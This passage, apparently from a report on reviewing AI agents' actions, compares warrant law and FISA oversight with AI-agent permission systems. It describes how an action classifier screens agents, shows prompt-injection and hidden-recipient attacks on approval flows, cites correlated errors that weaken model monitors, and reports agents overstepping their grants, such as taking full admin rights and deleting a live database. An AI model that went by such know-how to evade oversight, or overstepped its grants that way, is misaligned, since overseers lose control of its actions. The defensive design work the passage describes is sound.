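| Vendor of the agent | Indirectly, through sales | No | Little about the customer's business | Knows the agent, not the database |
| Second AI model | Nothing itself, though its maker may | Depends on who configures it | Only what the program supplies | Unevenly |

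The user is the most common reviewer and the least independent. An engineer who asked an agent to cut storage costs, and is then asked to approve a deletion, is in much the same position as the officers in Seattle, because the engineer already wants the deletion to go ahead.

A colleague is better, but one on the same team can have the same conflict of interest as the Ohio mayor whose village depended on fines. She gets no bonus for approving the deletion, but her team will miss its savings target if she refuses. If the user is also her manager, she has the second problem from *Coolidge*, because the person asking for permission is in charge. For a serious deletion, the obvious reviewer is whoever is responsible for the data, because that person has no interest in the savings and will get the complaints if the agent is wrong.

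The vendor has little reason to care about any single deletion, but it has a general interest in approving requests, because customers pay for an agent that finishes tasks and frequent refusals annoy them. It also has a reason to be cautious, since a serious accident would damage its reputation. In practice a vendor cannot examine each request by hand, so it influences decisions through the rules it builds into the product.

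The agent should not be able to choose who reviews its request. A program can assign requests by rota or by who owns the affected system, and it should attach any earlier refusal to later versions of the same request. Otherwise, an agent refused by one engineer could rephrase the request and send it to another. It might do this without anything we would call bad intent, since these agents normally try again after a failure.

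The debate over assisted dying suggests splitting the review between two people when one lacks the knowledge or authority to do all of it. Before an AI agent deletes data, for example, a database engineer can check whether anything still depends on it, while a privacy officer decides whether the company may lawfully destroy it. Each should be able to stop the deletion, because each checks something the other does not.

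### How Anthropic's classifier reviews an action

A second AI model can check thousands of actions that no person has time to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the action classifier in its coding agent worked when the company introduced it.

1. A separate filter scans whatever the agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a command, for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent sees the material.
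2. The agent proposes a tool call. The program lets harmless ones through at once, including reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which was a version of Claude called Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's own explanations and the results that its tools returned.
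4. The classifier gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
5. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and this time reasons step by step. It checks more than 20 rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the act.
6. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After repeated blocks, the program stops and asks the user.

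The classifier evaluates an action by what it would do, whatever it looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents. It also interprets the user's instructions narrowly. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work on a program), because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

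Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning mainly because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something can easily write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target certainly belongs to the agent. A magistrate relies heavily on an officer's explanation, but the officer gives it under oath. An agent risks nothing by making such claims, so ignoring its explanation loses less than ignoring the officer's would.

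The company removes tool results for a different reason. A web page might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to some address, and an agent that reads the page might obey. The classifier isn't given the page, so the same text can't mislead it too. Its input shows only that the agent is about to send passwords to a stranger and that the user never asked for this.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, and it did worse on a test set of actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions. With only the tool calls, it missed even fewer dangerous actions than with tool calls and user messages, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Combining tool calls and user messages was a compromise. The test set was small, so the differences may be larger or smaller elsewhere, but the explanation for them is plausible.

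The separation limits what the classifier can check. Suppose the agent has searched the logs and found that no program has read a database for 90 days. This version of the classifier would not receive that finding, because it is a tool result. It could check whether the user had authorised the deletion but not whether the database was unused. To check both, a company would need another reviewer, or a program that fetches the logs itself and passes them on without the agent's commentary.

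A further problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The worker agent's classifier would receive the coordinator's instruction where a user's message normally appears, and so might treat anything the coordinator ordered as authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the coordinator hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the person asked for. It checks the worker's actions again before the results return. In *Coolidge*, likewise, the warrant's validity depended on who had signed it.

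The agent does not control the classifier, and one of the classifier's rules blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. Users, however, can name the outside services they trust, change what the classifier blocks and add exceptions. This is reasonable for a programmer working on a private project. In a company, though, someone other than the person who wants the task finished should set those rules, because whoever writes the exceptions can decide many requests in advance.

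### When two models make the same mistake

Claude Code's classifier and the agent it checks come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes even though they are separate programs. If both treat a database called "old_bookings" as unused because of its name, the classifier's check adds very little.

In a hypothetical case, an agent considers 1,000 deletions and wrongly recommends 50. A reviewing model is also wrong about 50 of the 1,000. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will approve only two or three of the agent's 50 bad deletions. If half the mistakes are shared, it will approve 25. The reviewer is 95% accurate in both cases, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would not notice the difference. To estimate c, the share of wrong acts that review catches, the company has to test the reviewer on real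 mistakes made by its own agent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that shared mistakes are common. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer model from a different company therefore probably helps, but less than a manager might hope.

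Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how often models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both groups relied largely on test questions with known answers, which are quite different from deciding whether an agent should delete a database. The figures may also differ for the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, a company can measure whether models' errors are related, so it has no good reason to assume that they aren't.

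Giving the reviewer different information can help even if the two models are identical. A model that has spent an hour trying to free disk space may treat a database as an obstacle, while a fresh copy given only the user's request and the proposed deletion lacks that history. This is another reason to withhold the agent's reasoning from the reviewer. Withholding it does not help if both copies learned the same falsehood in training. To catch that, a company needs a person or a simple program, such as one that counts recent connections to the database.

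### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two human reviewers in one narrow situation, remote biometric identification. This means identifying a person at a distance by comparing, for example, a face on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

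The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these areas could do some of the most harm. Under the Act, rules of this kind were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The rule requires separate checks and competent people, but little else that courts expect of a magistrate. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. Two officers on the same investigation could therefore satisfy the rule, although neither would count as neutral under *Johnson*. The rule does address the risk that one tired or careless person accepts a false match.

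Article 14(5) does not apply to an agent deleting a database, but a company could adopt the same idea for its most dangerous actions. In the earlier example of a deletion with no undo, one reviewer who caught half of the wrong deletions prevented an expected loss of $4,000. A second who caught half of what the first missed would prevent another $2,000, for about $40 more in time and delay. The program should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has given theirs. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, the company spends the extra $40 without preventing any further loss.

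## What must be shown before permission is given

Two reviewers can agree that a database is 95% likely to be unused and still disagree about deleting it, because one requires more certainty than the other. Lawyers use the term "standard of proof" for how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. The right standard depends on how bad it would be to act on a false claim and how bad it would be not to act on a true one.

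### How sure a reviewer should be

Let q be the probability that an act is justified. This is 1 − p, where p is the chance that the act is wrong. Let Lw be the loss from wrongly permitting the act and Ld the loss from wrongly refusing it. Permission causes a loss only if the act is unjustified, so its expected loss is (1 − q) × Lw. Refusal causes a loss only if the act is justified, so its expected loss is q × Ld. It is better to permit the act when

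(1 − q) × Lw < q × Ld.

Adding q × Lw to both sides gives Lw < q × (Lw + Ld), so the reviewer should permit the act when

q > Lw / (Lw + Ld).

Suppose an agent asks to move a meeting, and wrongly moving it would cause as much trouble as wrongly leaving it alone. The threshold is then 0.5, so the reviewer should approve the move if it is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly deleting a family's photographs would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the threshold is 0.99.

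The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses. Their absolute size matters earlier, in deciding whether the request is worth a reviewer's time.

The table uses the three acts from the earlier calculation of whether review was worthwhile. Lw is the harm that remains after any recovery. The figures for Ld are invented.

| | Deleting a database, no undo | Same deletion, 48-hour undo | Routine file edit |
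|---|---|---|---|
| Lw, loss from wrongly permitting | $160,000 | $10,000 | $2 |
| Ld, loss from wrongly refusing | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8 |
| Probability needed | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.2 |

In that example the agent was right 95% of the time. A reviewer who knows nothing else should allow the deletion with the 48-hour undo but not the one without it.

The reviewer can also ask for more evidence before deciding. Suppose the log of recent connections would reveal four out of five databases that are still in use, and never gives a false alarm. A clean log raises the probability from 95% to about 99.0%, which is still too low for the deletion that can't be undone. If the data's owner, who would notice four out of five of the remaining mistakes, then agrees to the deletion, the probability rises to 99.8% and the reviewer can approve it.

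### The standards that courts use

An American magistrate may issue a search warrant if there is probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court described this as "a fair probability" that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. Police had received an anonymous letter that accused a married couple of dealing drugs and predicted how they would fetch the next load from Florida. Officers confirmed much of the predicted journey before they applied for a warrant. The court held that the judge could rely on the letter because the police had independently corroborated most of it.

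Courts have declined to define probable cause as a specific probability, but it does not require that a search be more likely than not to find evidence. If the threshold were about 40%, for illustration, the formula would imply that wrongly refusing a search is one and a half times as bad as wrongly permitting one. That might be right for a suspected kidnapper's house and wrong for a suspected shoplifter's, but the same standard applies to both.

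"Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". According to the LSU Law Center, American courts use it in civil cases where someone may lose their liberty and not just money, such as deportation or commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

Missouri also applied the "clear and convincing evidence" standard to ending life support. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked a state hospital to stop feeding her by tube. The staff refused without a court's approval. The main evidence of her wishes was that, about a year before the crash, she had told a housemate she would not want to live as a "vegetable". A trial judge authorised the withdrawal, but Missouri's highest court reversed that decision because the evidence was not clear and convincing.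 In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution let Missouri set this standard.

The majority's reasoning was similar to the formula. A demanding standard puts more of the risk of error on the side that has to meet it. The majority thought this acceptable because a wrong decision to continue treatment might later be corrected, for example if new evidence of the patient's wishes emerged, whereas a wrong decision to stop "is not susceptible of correction". New evidence did emerge later in 1990, when former colleagues recalled similar conversations with Cruzan. A Missouri judge allowed the withdrawal, and she died that December.

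Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient. The case of OQD, who was tube-fed in London for years without review, supports his objection. A wrong refusal does little harm only if the case is reviewed again soon, so a refusal under a high standard of proof needs a date for the next review.

Judges in England and Wales make the same decision without a raised standard of proof. They settle disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, accepting a fact if it is more likely than not to be true. They then decide what is in the patient's best interests, considering the patient's wishes, the burdens of treatment and the prospect of recovery, with a strong presumption in favour of keeping the patient alive. The gravity of the decision affects only this weighing. A judge can therefore act on fairly good evidence of a patient's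 wishes when treatment also offers no benefit, which Missouri's rule would not allow. The disadvantage is that two judges may weigh the same facts differently.

A company could use both methods. A fixed threshold suits daily requests, such as deletions of old test data, because different reviewers can apply it consistently. A rare decision with many competing interests, such as closing a service that some customers still depend on, needs the fuller weighing of those interests.

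### Where irreversibility does not raise the standard

American law sometimes requires stronger evidence for irreversible actions. The US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state ends someone's parental rights, partly because the decision is final. But a search requires only probable cause, even though it permanently exposes whatever the officers read.

For the most intrusive searches, courts also consider the harm the search itself would do. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Cruzan* quotes *Winston v. Lee* (1985), in which prosecutors wanted surgeons to remove a bullet from a suspect's chest. The court held that such an operation may be unreasonable "even if likely to produce evidence of a crime". Greater certainty that the bullet was there would not have settled the question, because the surgery would have harmed the suspect either way.

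An agent may likewise be certain that deleting a folder of old security logs will free the disk space it needs, but the deletion may still be a bad idea because investigators will want the logs. The q in the formula therefore has to be the probability that the act is justified overall, not just that it will work.

The Texas procedure for ending treatment puts the burden of proof on the family, the side that wants to prevent the irreversible act. The family has to justify any extra time, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The formula would put the burden on the hospital, at least while a transfer remains possible, because a few more days of treatment are usually easier to put right than a death.

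### When the reviewer hears only one side

A high standard gives little protection if the applicant chooses the facts. A reviewer who sees only favourable evidence may honestly conclude that q is 0.99. This is the main weakness of an ex parte application, in which the decision-maker hears only from the party making the request. Police usually apply for search warrants this way because a suspect who knew about the search could destroy the evidence.

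Judge Harold Stump of DeKalb County, Indiana, had no such reason on 9 July 1971, when Ora McFarlin asked him to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. According to the ABA Journal article *March 28, 1978*, the petition described Linda as mentally disabled, although her progress at school was normal for her age, and the operation as being in her "best interest". The judge met only McFarlin and her lawyer. He held no hearing, appointed nobody to represent Linda, and signed the petition the same day. Six days later McFarlin took her to hospital, where Linda was told she was having her appendix out.

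Linda had no protection before the operation, and she learned the truth only after she had married and could not become pregnant. She sued the judge, but the US Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that he was immune from damages. The vote was five to three, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

Stump's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that his client was an experienced judge of "the highest integrity". Even if he was, he could not discover what was missing from the petition through integrity alone. He might have found out from a school report or a short conversation with Linda.

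An opinion by Chief Justice Barney describes a case that went differently. The parents of a severely disabled girl had decided that sterilisation was in her best interests. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, somehow heard about the plan and sued. A court halted the operation until it could hold a hearing and appointed someone to represent the girl, but she received this protection only because outsiders happened to find out.

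### False statements and missing facts

The law can also punish a dishonest application afterwards. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the lawyer for a man accused of rape wanted to show that the affidavit behind a search warrant was false. The affidavit reported what two people at the man's workplace had told officers about his clothes, but the lawyer said both would deny speaking to those officers. Delaware's highest court had held that a defendant could never challenge the truth of an officer's sworn statements in a warrant affidavit.

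The US Supreme Court reversed that decision and set out a procedure:

1. The defendant makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.
2. The judge sets the disputed statement aside. If the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause, the warrant stands.
3. Otherwise the defendant gets a hearing. If he proves the falsehood there on the balance of probabilities, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence that the search produced.

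This procedure does not cover honest mistakes, even careless ones. It also mainly helps people who later face charges, since they can raise the problem at trial. Officers may put less into an application when a challenge is unlikely. The UNC School of Government's *What I Learned from Reviewing 279 Search Warrants* mentions that some warrants to search homes after apparent suicides and overdoses rested on "rather perfunctory showings". This is one reader's impression of North Carolina records, but it is what one would expect given the incentives.

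The incentives are weaker still in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States. In 2016 and 2017 it granted four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The government is the only party before this court. When Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, presented his findings to a Senate committee, no later adversarial hearing had ever tested one of the court's orders (Horowitz, 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

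In August 2016, FBI lawyers thought the evidence against Page was a "close call" and did not apply. They went ahead after receiving reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports. The investigators did not pass this on to the Justice Department, so it was missing from the three renewal applications.

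All four applications also omitted that another government agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. This could have given an innocent explanation for some of what looked suspicious.

Horowitz counted seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last. They made the case against Page look stronger than it was. He found no evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead the court, but he was not satisfied with their explanations. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Horowitz did not speculate about whether the court would have refused a complete application.

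The case agents seem to have looked for facts that supported the application and given too little attention to those that did not. This can happen without anyone lying. An AI agent working towards a goal can make the same mistake, and each new request may repeat the errors in the last one.

### Accuracy files and a lawyer for the other side

The FBI already had the Woods Procedures to prevent such errors. Under these procedures, staff keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. The investigators in Page's case had not followed them properly, so Horowitz's office checked whether other investigators had.

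The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), as quoted by Lawfare, found 209 errors in 29 applications concerning Americans. Officials considered four of the errors material. In another 209 places, the file lacked a supporting document that the FBI later found in other records. For four applications, the FBI could not find the original file. Gordon (2020) explains that staff did not always recheck old facts at renewal, so errors could pass from one application to the next.

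These results are less alarming than the Page case. The Washington Times (2021) reported that officials did not think any of the 209 errors had undermined probable cause. But checking that the file supports every statement in an application cannot reveal what the application leaves out, and omissions were a large part of the problem with Page.

Congress had already provided for outside advisers in 2015, and *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) examines their first five years. The court could call on them when a case raised a novel or significant question of law, but the problems with the Page applications were mainly factual.

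The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) requires the court to have at least one lawyer examine any government application to monitor an American. The lawyer writes to the judge about the strength of the evidence and any weaknesses, and recommends approval, refusal or changes. The government must swear to its facts, summarise the investigative techniques it has already used, and disclose anything it knows that might weaken its case. To extend an order, it must report what the surveillance has produced so far or explain why it has produced nothing.

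These are good reforms, but the lawyer still works for the court and cannot ask the target for an explanation. If nobody in the government mentions a fact like Page's work with the other agency, the lawyer may have no way to discover it.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the continuing argument over Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages, including those they exchange with Americans, without a separate court order for each person. The section lapsed in June 2026, though collection continues under a certification that the court approved in March. Campaigners want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collection for an American's messages. Under the 2024 Act, FBI staff had to write down the specific facts that justified such a search, but a supervisor or lawyer inside the FBI could approve it.

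### What an agent's request should contain

An agent that asks for permission usually writes the request and supplies the facts in it, much as the FBI did with Page. A request such as "This database appears unused. Delete it?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. A sound request states the agent's purpose, its evidence, the alternatives it has tried, the worst plausible result and how to recover if the agent is wrong. The table shows what such a request could look like for this database.

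| Part of the request | What the agent writes | What should come from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce storage costs, as the user asked on Monday | The user's original instruction |
| Evidence for and against | No program has read it for 90 days, but a finance document mentions it | The connection log |
| Alternatives tried | Compressed the data, which saved too little | The current size and monthly cost |
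| Worst case | Permanent loss of past customers' bookings | The owner's record of what the database holds |
| Way back | Restore yesterday's backup, which takes about an hour | The backup's location, its date and the last successful test |

A reviewer who knows the purpose of a proposed action can notice when it goes beyond the task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check compared the request with the role and caught the mismatch.

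An agent is most likely to leave out the evidence against the act it wants to take. American law requires an official to certify that the application's lawyers know about any contrary facts. An agent faces no penalty for a false certificate, so its promise of full disclosure gives little assurance. It is better to make the agent run a specific search for contrary evidence, such as signs that a database is still in use, and have the program attach the results, whatever they are.

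A company can also keep something like a Woods file automatically. Each factual statement in the request would link to the record that supports it, and the program would reject a request with a missing link before a person saw it. If the agent repeats the request a month later, the program should fetch the records again. Software can do this kind of bookkeeping in seconds, though FBI staff found it hard to keep up.

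A reviewer can also use the second step of the *Franks* procedure, and can do so before the agent acts. The reviewer ignores every statement that rests only on the agent's word and considers whether the remaining facts still justify the deletion. If they don't, the reviewer should check the missing fact or refuse. The reviewer doesn't need to work out whether the agent was lying, reckless or mistaken, because the deletion would do the same damage in each case.

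### Which facts should bypass the agent

The most important facts to obtain independently are those that would change the decision and that the agent could easily get wrong. For a deletion, these are usually what the target contains, who depends on it, and whether a usable backup would survive. The PocketOS agent might have written in good faith that the storage belonged to the test environment. A reviewer with only that statement could easily have approved the deletion, but Railway's records would have shown that the storage held the live database.

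Anthropic now gives its action classifier more facts of this kind. The program checks for unsaved changes and now also reports whether a code repository is public or private, and the classifier has explicit rules about who may receive sensitive data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after these and other improvements. The share of dangerous actions that the classifier failed to block fell from 12% to 7%.

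Anthropic had never seen some of the cases in the test set. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of what the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of what the earlier version had caught. This suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the failures it knew about. But the company made several changes at once, so the result does not show how much the extra facts contributed. Apollo also designed the cases to be difficult, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

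This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier test, in which the classifier did worse when given the agent's explanations and tool results. Here, the program looks up the new facts directly instead of getting them through the agent.

### Who speaks for the people affected

The people whose bookings are in the database may know something that neither the agent nor the reviewer does. Police cannot warn a suspect about a search, but a company can usually tell its customers before it deletes their records, because they have no reason to sabotage the deletion. The company should therefore decide a request without hearing from them only as an exception, and for a specific reason, such as an investigation into fraud by the customer concerned.

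When the company has too many people to ask, or cannot reach them, it can appoint someone to represent them. A privacy officer might do this for customers, and a staff representative for employees. The representative needs access to the underlying records, because someone who sees only the agent's summary will find it hard to object to anything.

A representative may also agree with the applicant. Cruzan's court-appointed guardian believed that ending the tube feeding was in her best interest, but he appealed against the trial judge's approval because he thought a higher court should consider such a new question. The US Supreme Court noted, without criticising him, that a guardian can act in good faith without really opposing the family. A company can reduce this problem by requiring the representative to write down the best argument against the act, even if they would approve it.

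For smaller decisions, a second AI model could write that argument, as the court's lawyer now does for surveillance applications. The model should be able to search the records but not change them. When reviewing the request to delete the old bookings, it might find that a customer had asked for a copy of their rental history the week before and that nobody had replied.

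## What exactly a permission covers, and when it expires

Suppose a reviewer has seen good evidence and tells an agent that it may delete the old bookings database. The approval could cover that one database or every database the agent thinks is unused. It could last ten minutes or until somebody cancels it. Judges have faced the same questions about search warrants, because a vague warrant leaves the officer to make decisions that the judge should make.

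### General warrants and the rule against them

In eighteenth-century England, secretaries of state issued general warrants to find the people behind publications the government considered seditious. A general warrant left out an essential detail, such as the suspect's name, so the officers decided whom to arrest or whose papers to take. Officers searched the house of John Wilkes, a journalist and member of Parliament, under a warrant that did not name him. Wilkes sued, and in *Wilkes v Wood* (1763) Lord Camden told the jury that the law gave ministers no such power.

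The warrant in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) named the writer John Entick but was very general about which of his belongings officers could take, according to Endicott's *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* Lawyers often cite the case as the decision against general warrants, but Lord Camden's main objection was that no law let a secretary of state authorise the search, however precise the warrant. The cases of the 1760s together established that a warrant must specify whom officers may arrest and what they may search for, according to the London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington*.

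American revolutionaries wanted to keep this protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution therefore requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Lawyers call this requirement particularity.

A precise application does not make up for a vague warrant. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), a federal agent's application to search a Montana ranch listed automatic weapons, grenades, rocket launchers and related receipts. But in the warrant's space for the things to be seized, he typed a description of the ranch's two-storey blue house, and the magistrate signed it. The Court held the warrant invalid, even though the agent said he had searched only for the items in his application.

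The warrant did not show whether the magistrate had agreed to everything in the application. The magistrate might have approved a search for grenades but not a search through the family's papers for receipts. Only the officers' own restraint limited the search, and the family had no document showing where the officers had to stop.

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that the search was unlawful, but thought the agent had made an honest clerical mistake and should not be liable for it. He complained that the ruling would make police attend more to "the correctness of paper forms than substantive rights". This is a fair point about an officer who has to type the same list three times, but a company has no such excuse, because software can copy the details of a request straight into the permission.

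### When a permission goes stale

A precise permission can still be out of date. An informant's sighting of drugs in a house last March is weak evidence that they are there today. Lawyers call such evidence stale. In *Sgro v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence for a warrant must concern facts close in time to its issue. At the time, a warrant became void after ten days, and the official who issued it had no power to extend it. Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* now gives officers at most 14 days to carry out a warrant.

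The facts can also change within those 14 days, for example if the police learn that the drugs have gone. A time limit is a rough substitute for checking whether this has happened, and courts sometimes treat it that way. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Meamen Nyah* (2019) describes a case in which officers missed the 14-day limit on a warrant for a man's Facebook pictures. The appeals court allowed the evidence anyway, because there was still probable cause after the deadline.

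A permission can also depend on a future event. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), a man had ordered an illegal videotape from a website run by an undercover postal inspector. A magistrate issued a warrant to search his house, which officers could use only after the parcel had been taken inside. The court upheld this kind of warrant if the judge has good reason to believe both that the condition will occur and that officers will then find the evidence. Without the first requirement, a judge could issue a warrant for every house in the country, to be used if contraband was ever delivered there.

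The condition in Grubbs's case appeared in the officer's affidavit but not in the warrant, and the court held that this was enough. Justice David Souter, writing for three justices, warned the government not to rely on such omissions, because a warrant should state when its authority begins.

Souter's caution is the better guide for agents. Suppose a manager allows an agent to delete the old database once its replacement has run for seven days without an error. If that condition is written into the permission, the program can check the error log and refuse an early deletion, instead of relying on the agent to remember and interpret what was said in the conversation. The permission also needs a final date. Otherwise, if the replacement kept failing, the approval would stay in the system for months and could take effect after everyone had forgotten it.

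### Standing permissions

Many users of coding agents give much broader permissions than these, including standing permissions, which approve a whole class of future actions at once. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed commands that the computer carries out) run without asking for approval. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

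Five per cent of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing a tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. The company does not make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with a rule. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to support its move to automated checking, but that is little reason to doubt a count of people's settings.

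A rule that allows every Python command is broader than it looks. It mentions only one tool, but Python is a general programming language, and a command can delete a database, email a file or change a password. The user has specified the tool but not the target or the effect, so the agent decides those, much as officers did under a general warrant. The rule also has no end date. Someone who wrote it in March for a hobby project may have forgotten it by June, when the agent has a key to a live system.

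The comparison is imperfect, because a general warrant exposed other people's houses to search, while a programmer who writes such a rule mostly risks their own files. But if the computer can reach a company's customer records, the rule puts other people at risk too.

Some standing permissions are precise enough to be safe. For example, a manager could let an agent send the sales summary to one address once a week until the end of the year. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, accepts a standing rule if the system can derive from it a specific permission for each action, covering all the action's details. The sales rule passes this test because the program can check every message against it. A rule allowing all Python commands fails because nobody considered what those commands would do. Claude Code now suspends rules this broad in auto mode and restores them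 when the user leaves it.

### Approving a description instead of an action

A person can also approve one action and get another. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, which are software makers' notices about flaws they have fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. For example, a person saw part of a command and the product ran all of it. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is elsewhere.

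In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a hidden recipient and then asks for permission to email the report to the boss. The request is accurate but omits the hidden recipient, so a careful user who sees only the agent's description has no reason to refuse.

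Under European banking rules, the code that approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues call this idea effect binding and extend it to every detail of an agent's action.

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control.
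2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form that includes the tool, every recipient or file, and all other details. It then calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. If the company's policy requires approval, the gateway stores the action and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has written from the stored action. The card lists every recipient in its title and makes hidden characters visible. The agent's own explanation is in a closed box marked as untrusted.
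5. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a key that the agent does not have.
6. The gateway carries out the stored action once. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses them.

The researchers tested this design in 27,108 scripted trials with simulated human approvers. Four of the attacks misused an approval the user had already given, for instance by changing the details or using it twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session rather than a particular action, and none succeeded against the full design. These results are expected, but the concern is practical, because the researchers examined ten existing systems for running agents, and in four of the eight where they could test this, the action could change after approval.

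The faithful display matters when the agent misdescribes its request. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public set of security tests. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote it. These figures assume an approver who compares the card with the task. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the gateway's card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the success rate to 5%.

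They also tested 15 current language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, but in most of those refusals they cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real reports. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

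The trials involved no people, so they cannot show how often a busy engineer would notice an extra recipient. Binding the approval to the action is the more dependable part of the design because it works even if nobody reads the card carefully. The phone seems less important, since a faithful card on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons. However, none of the tests involved tampering with that computer's display.

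The design also lets a user allow similar actions in future. The gateway then fixes every recipient, account and file, lets only an amount or a short text vary within limits, caps the number of uses and sets an expiry date. In one attack, the agent tried to redirect a later message to a new recipient. Offering this kind of permission cut the attack's success from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive simulated approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because a single careless click then covered later messages too.

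### An approval withdrawn halfway through

Tying an approval to an exact action does not help if the approval is no longer valid. Suppose an agent is preparing to install build 41, a new version of a company's booking site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The release manager approves build 41 for the live site, and the agent reads the approval |
| 14:02 | The agent starts testing and packaging the build |
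| 14:15 | The manager learns that build 41 shows wrong prices and withdraws the approval |
| 14:20 | The agent asks the server to install build 41 |

A server that checks the build and destination against the approval will install the build, because neither has changed. This can happen even if the agent is neither malicious nor careless, since it read a valid approval 20 minutes earlier and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

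Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorisation, makes the server check again at the moment the effect becomes permanent. It requires:

- a permission that is still in force and covers this exact action;
- the facts on which the permission depended, such as the current price list;
- completion of any earlier steps, such as the tests;
- an exact match between the request and the approved action;
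- a valid route for the request, so that it does not come from a branch of work that someone has cancelled.

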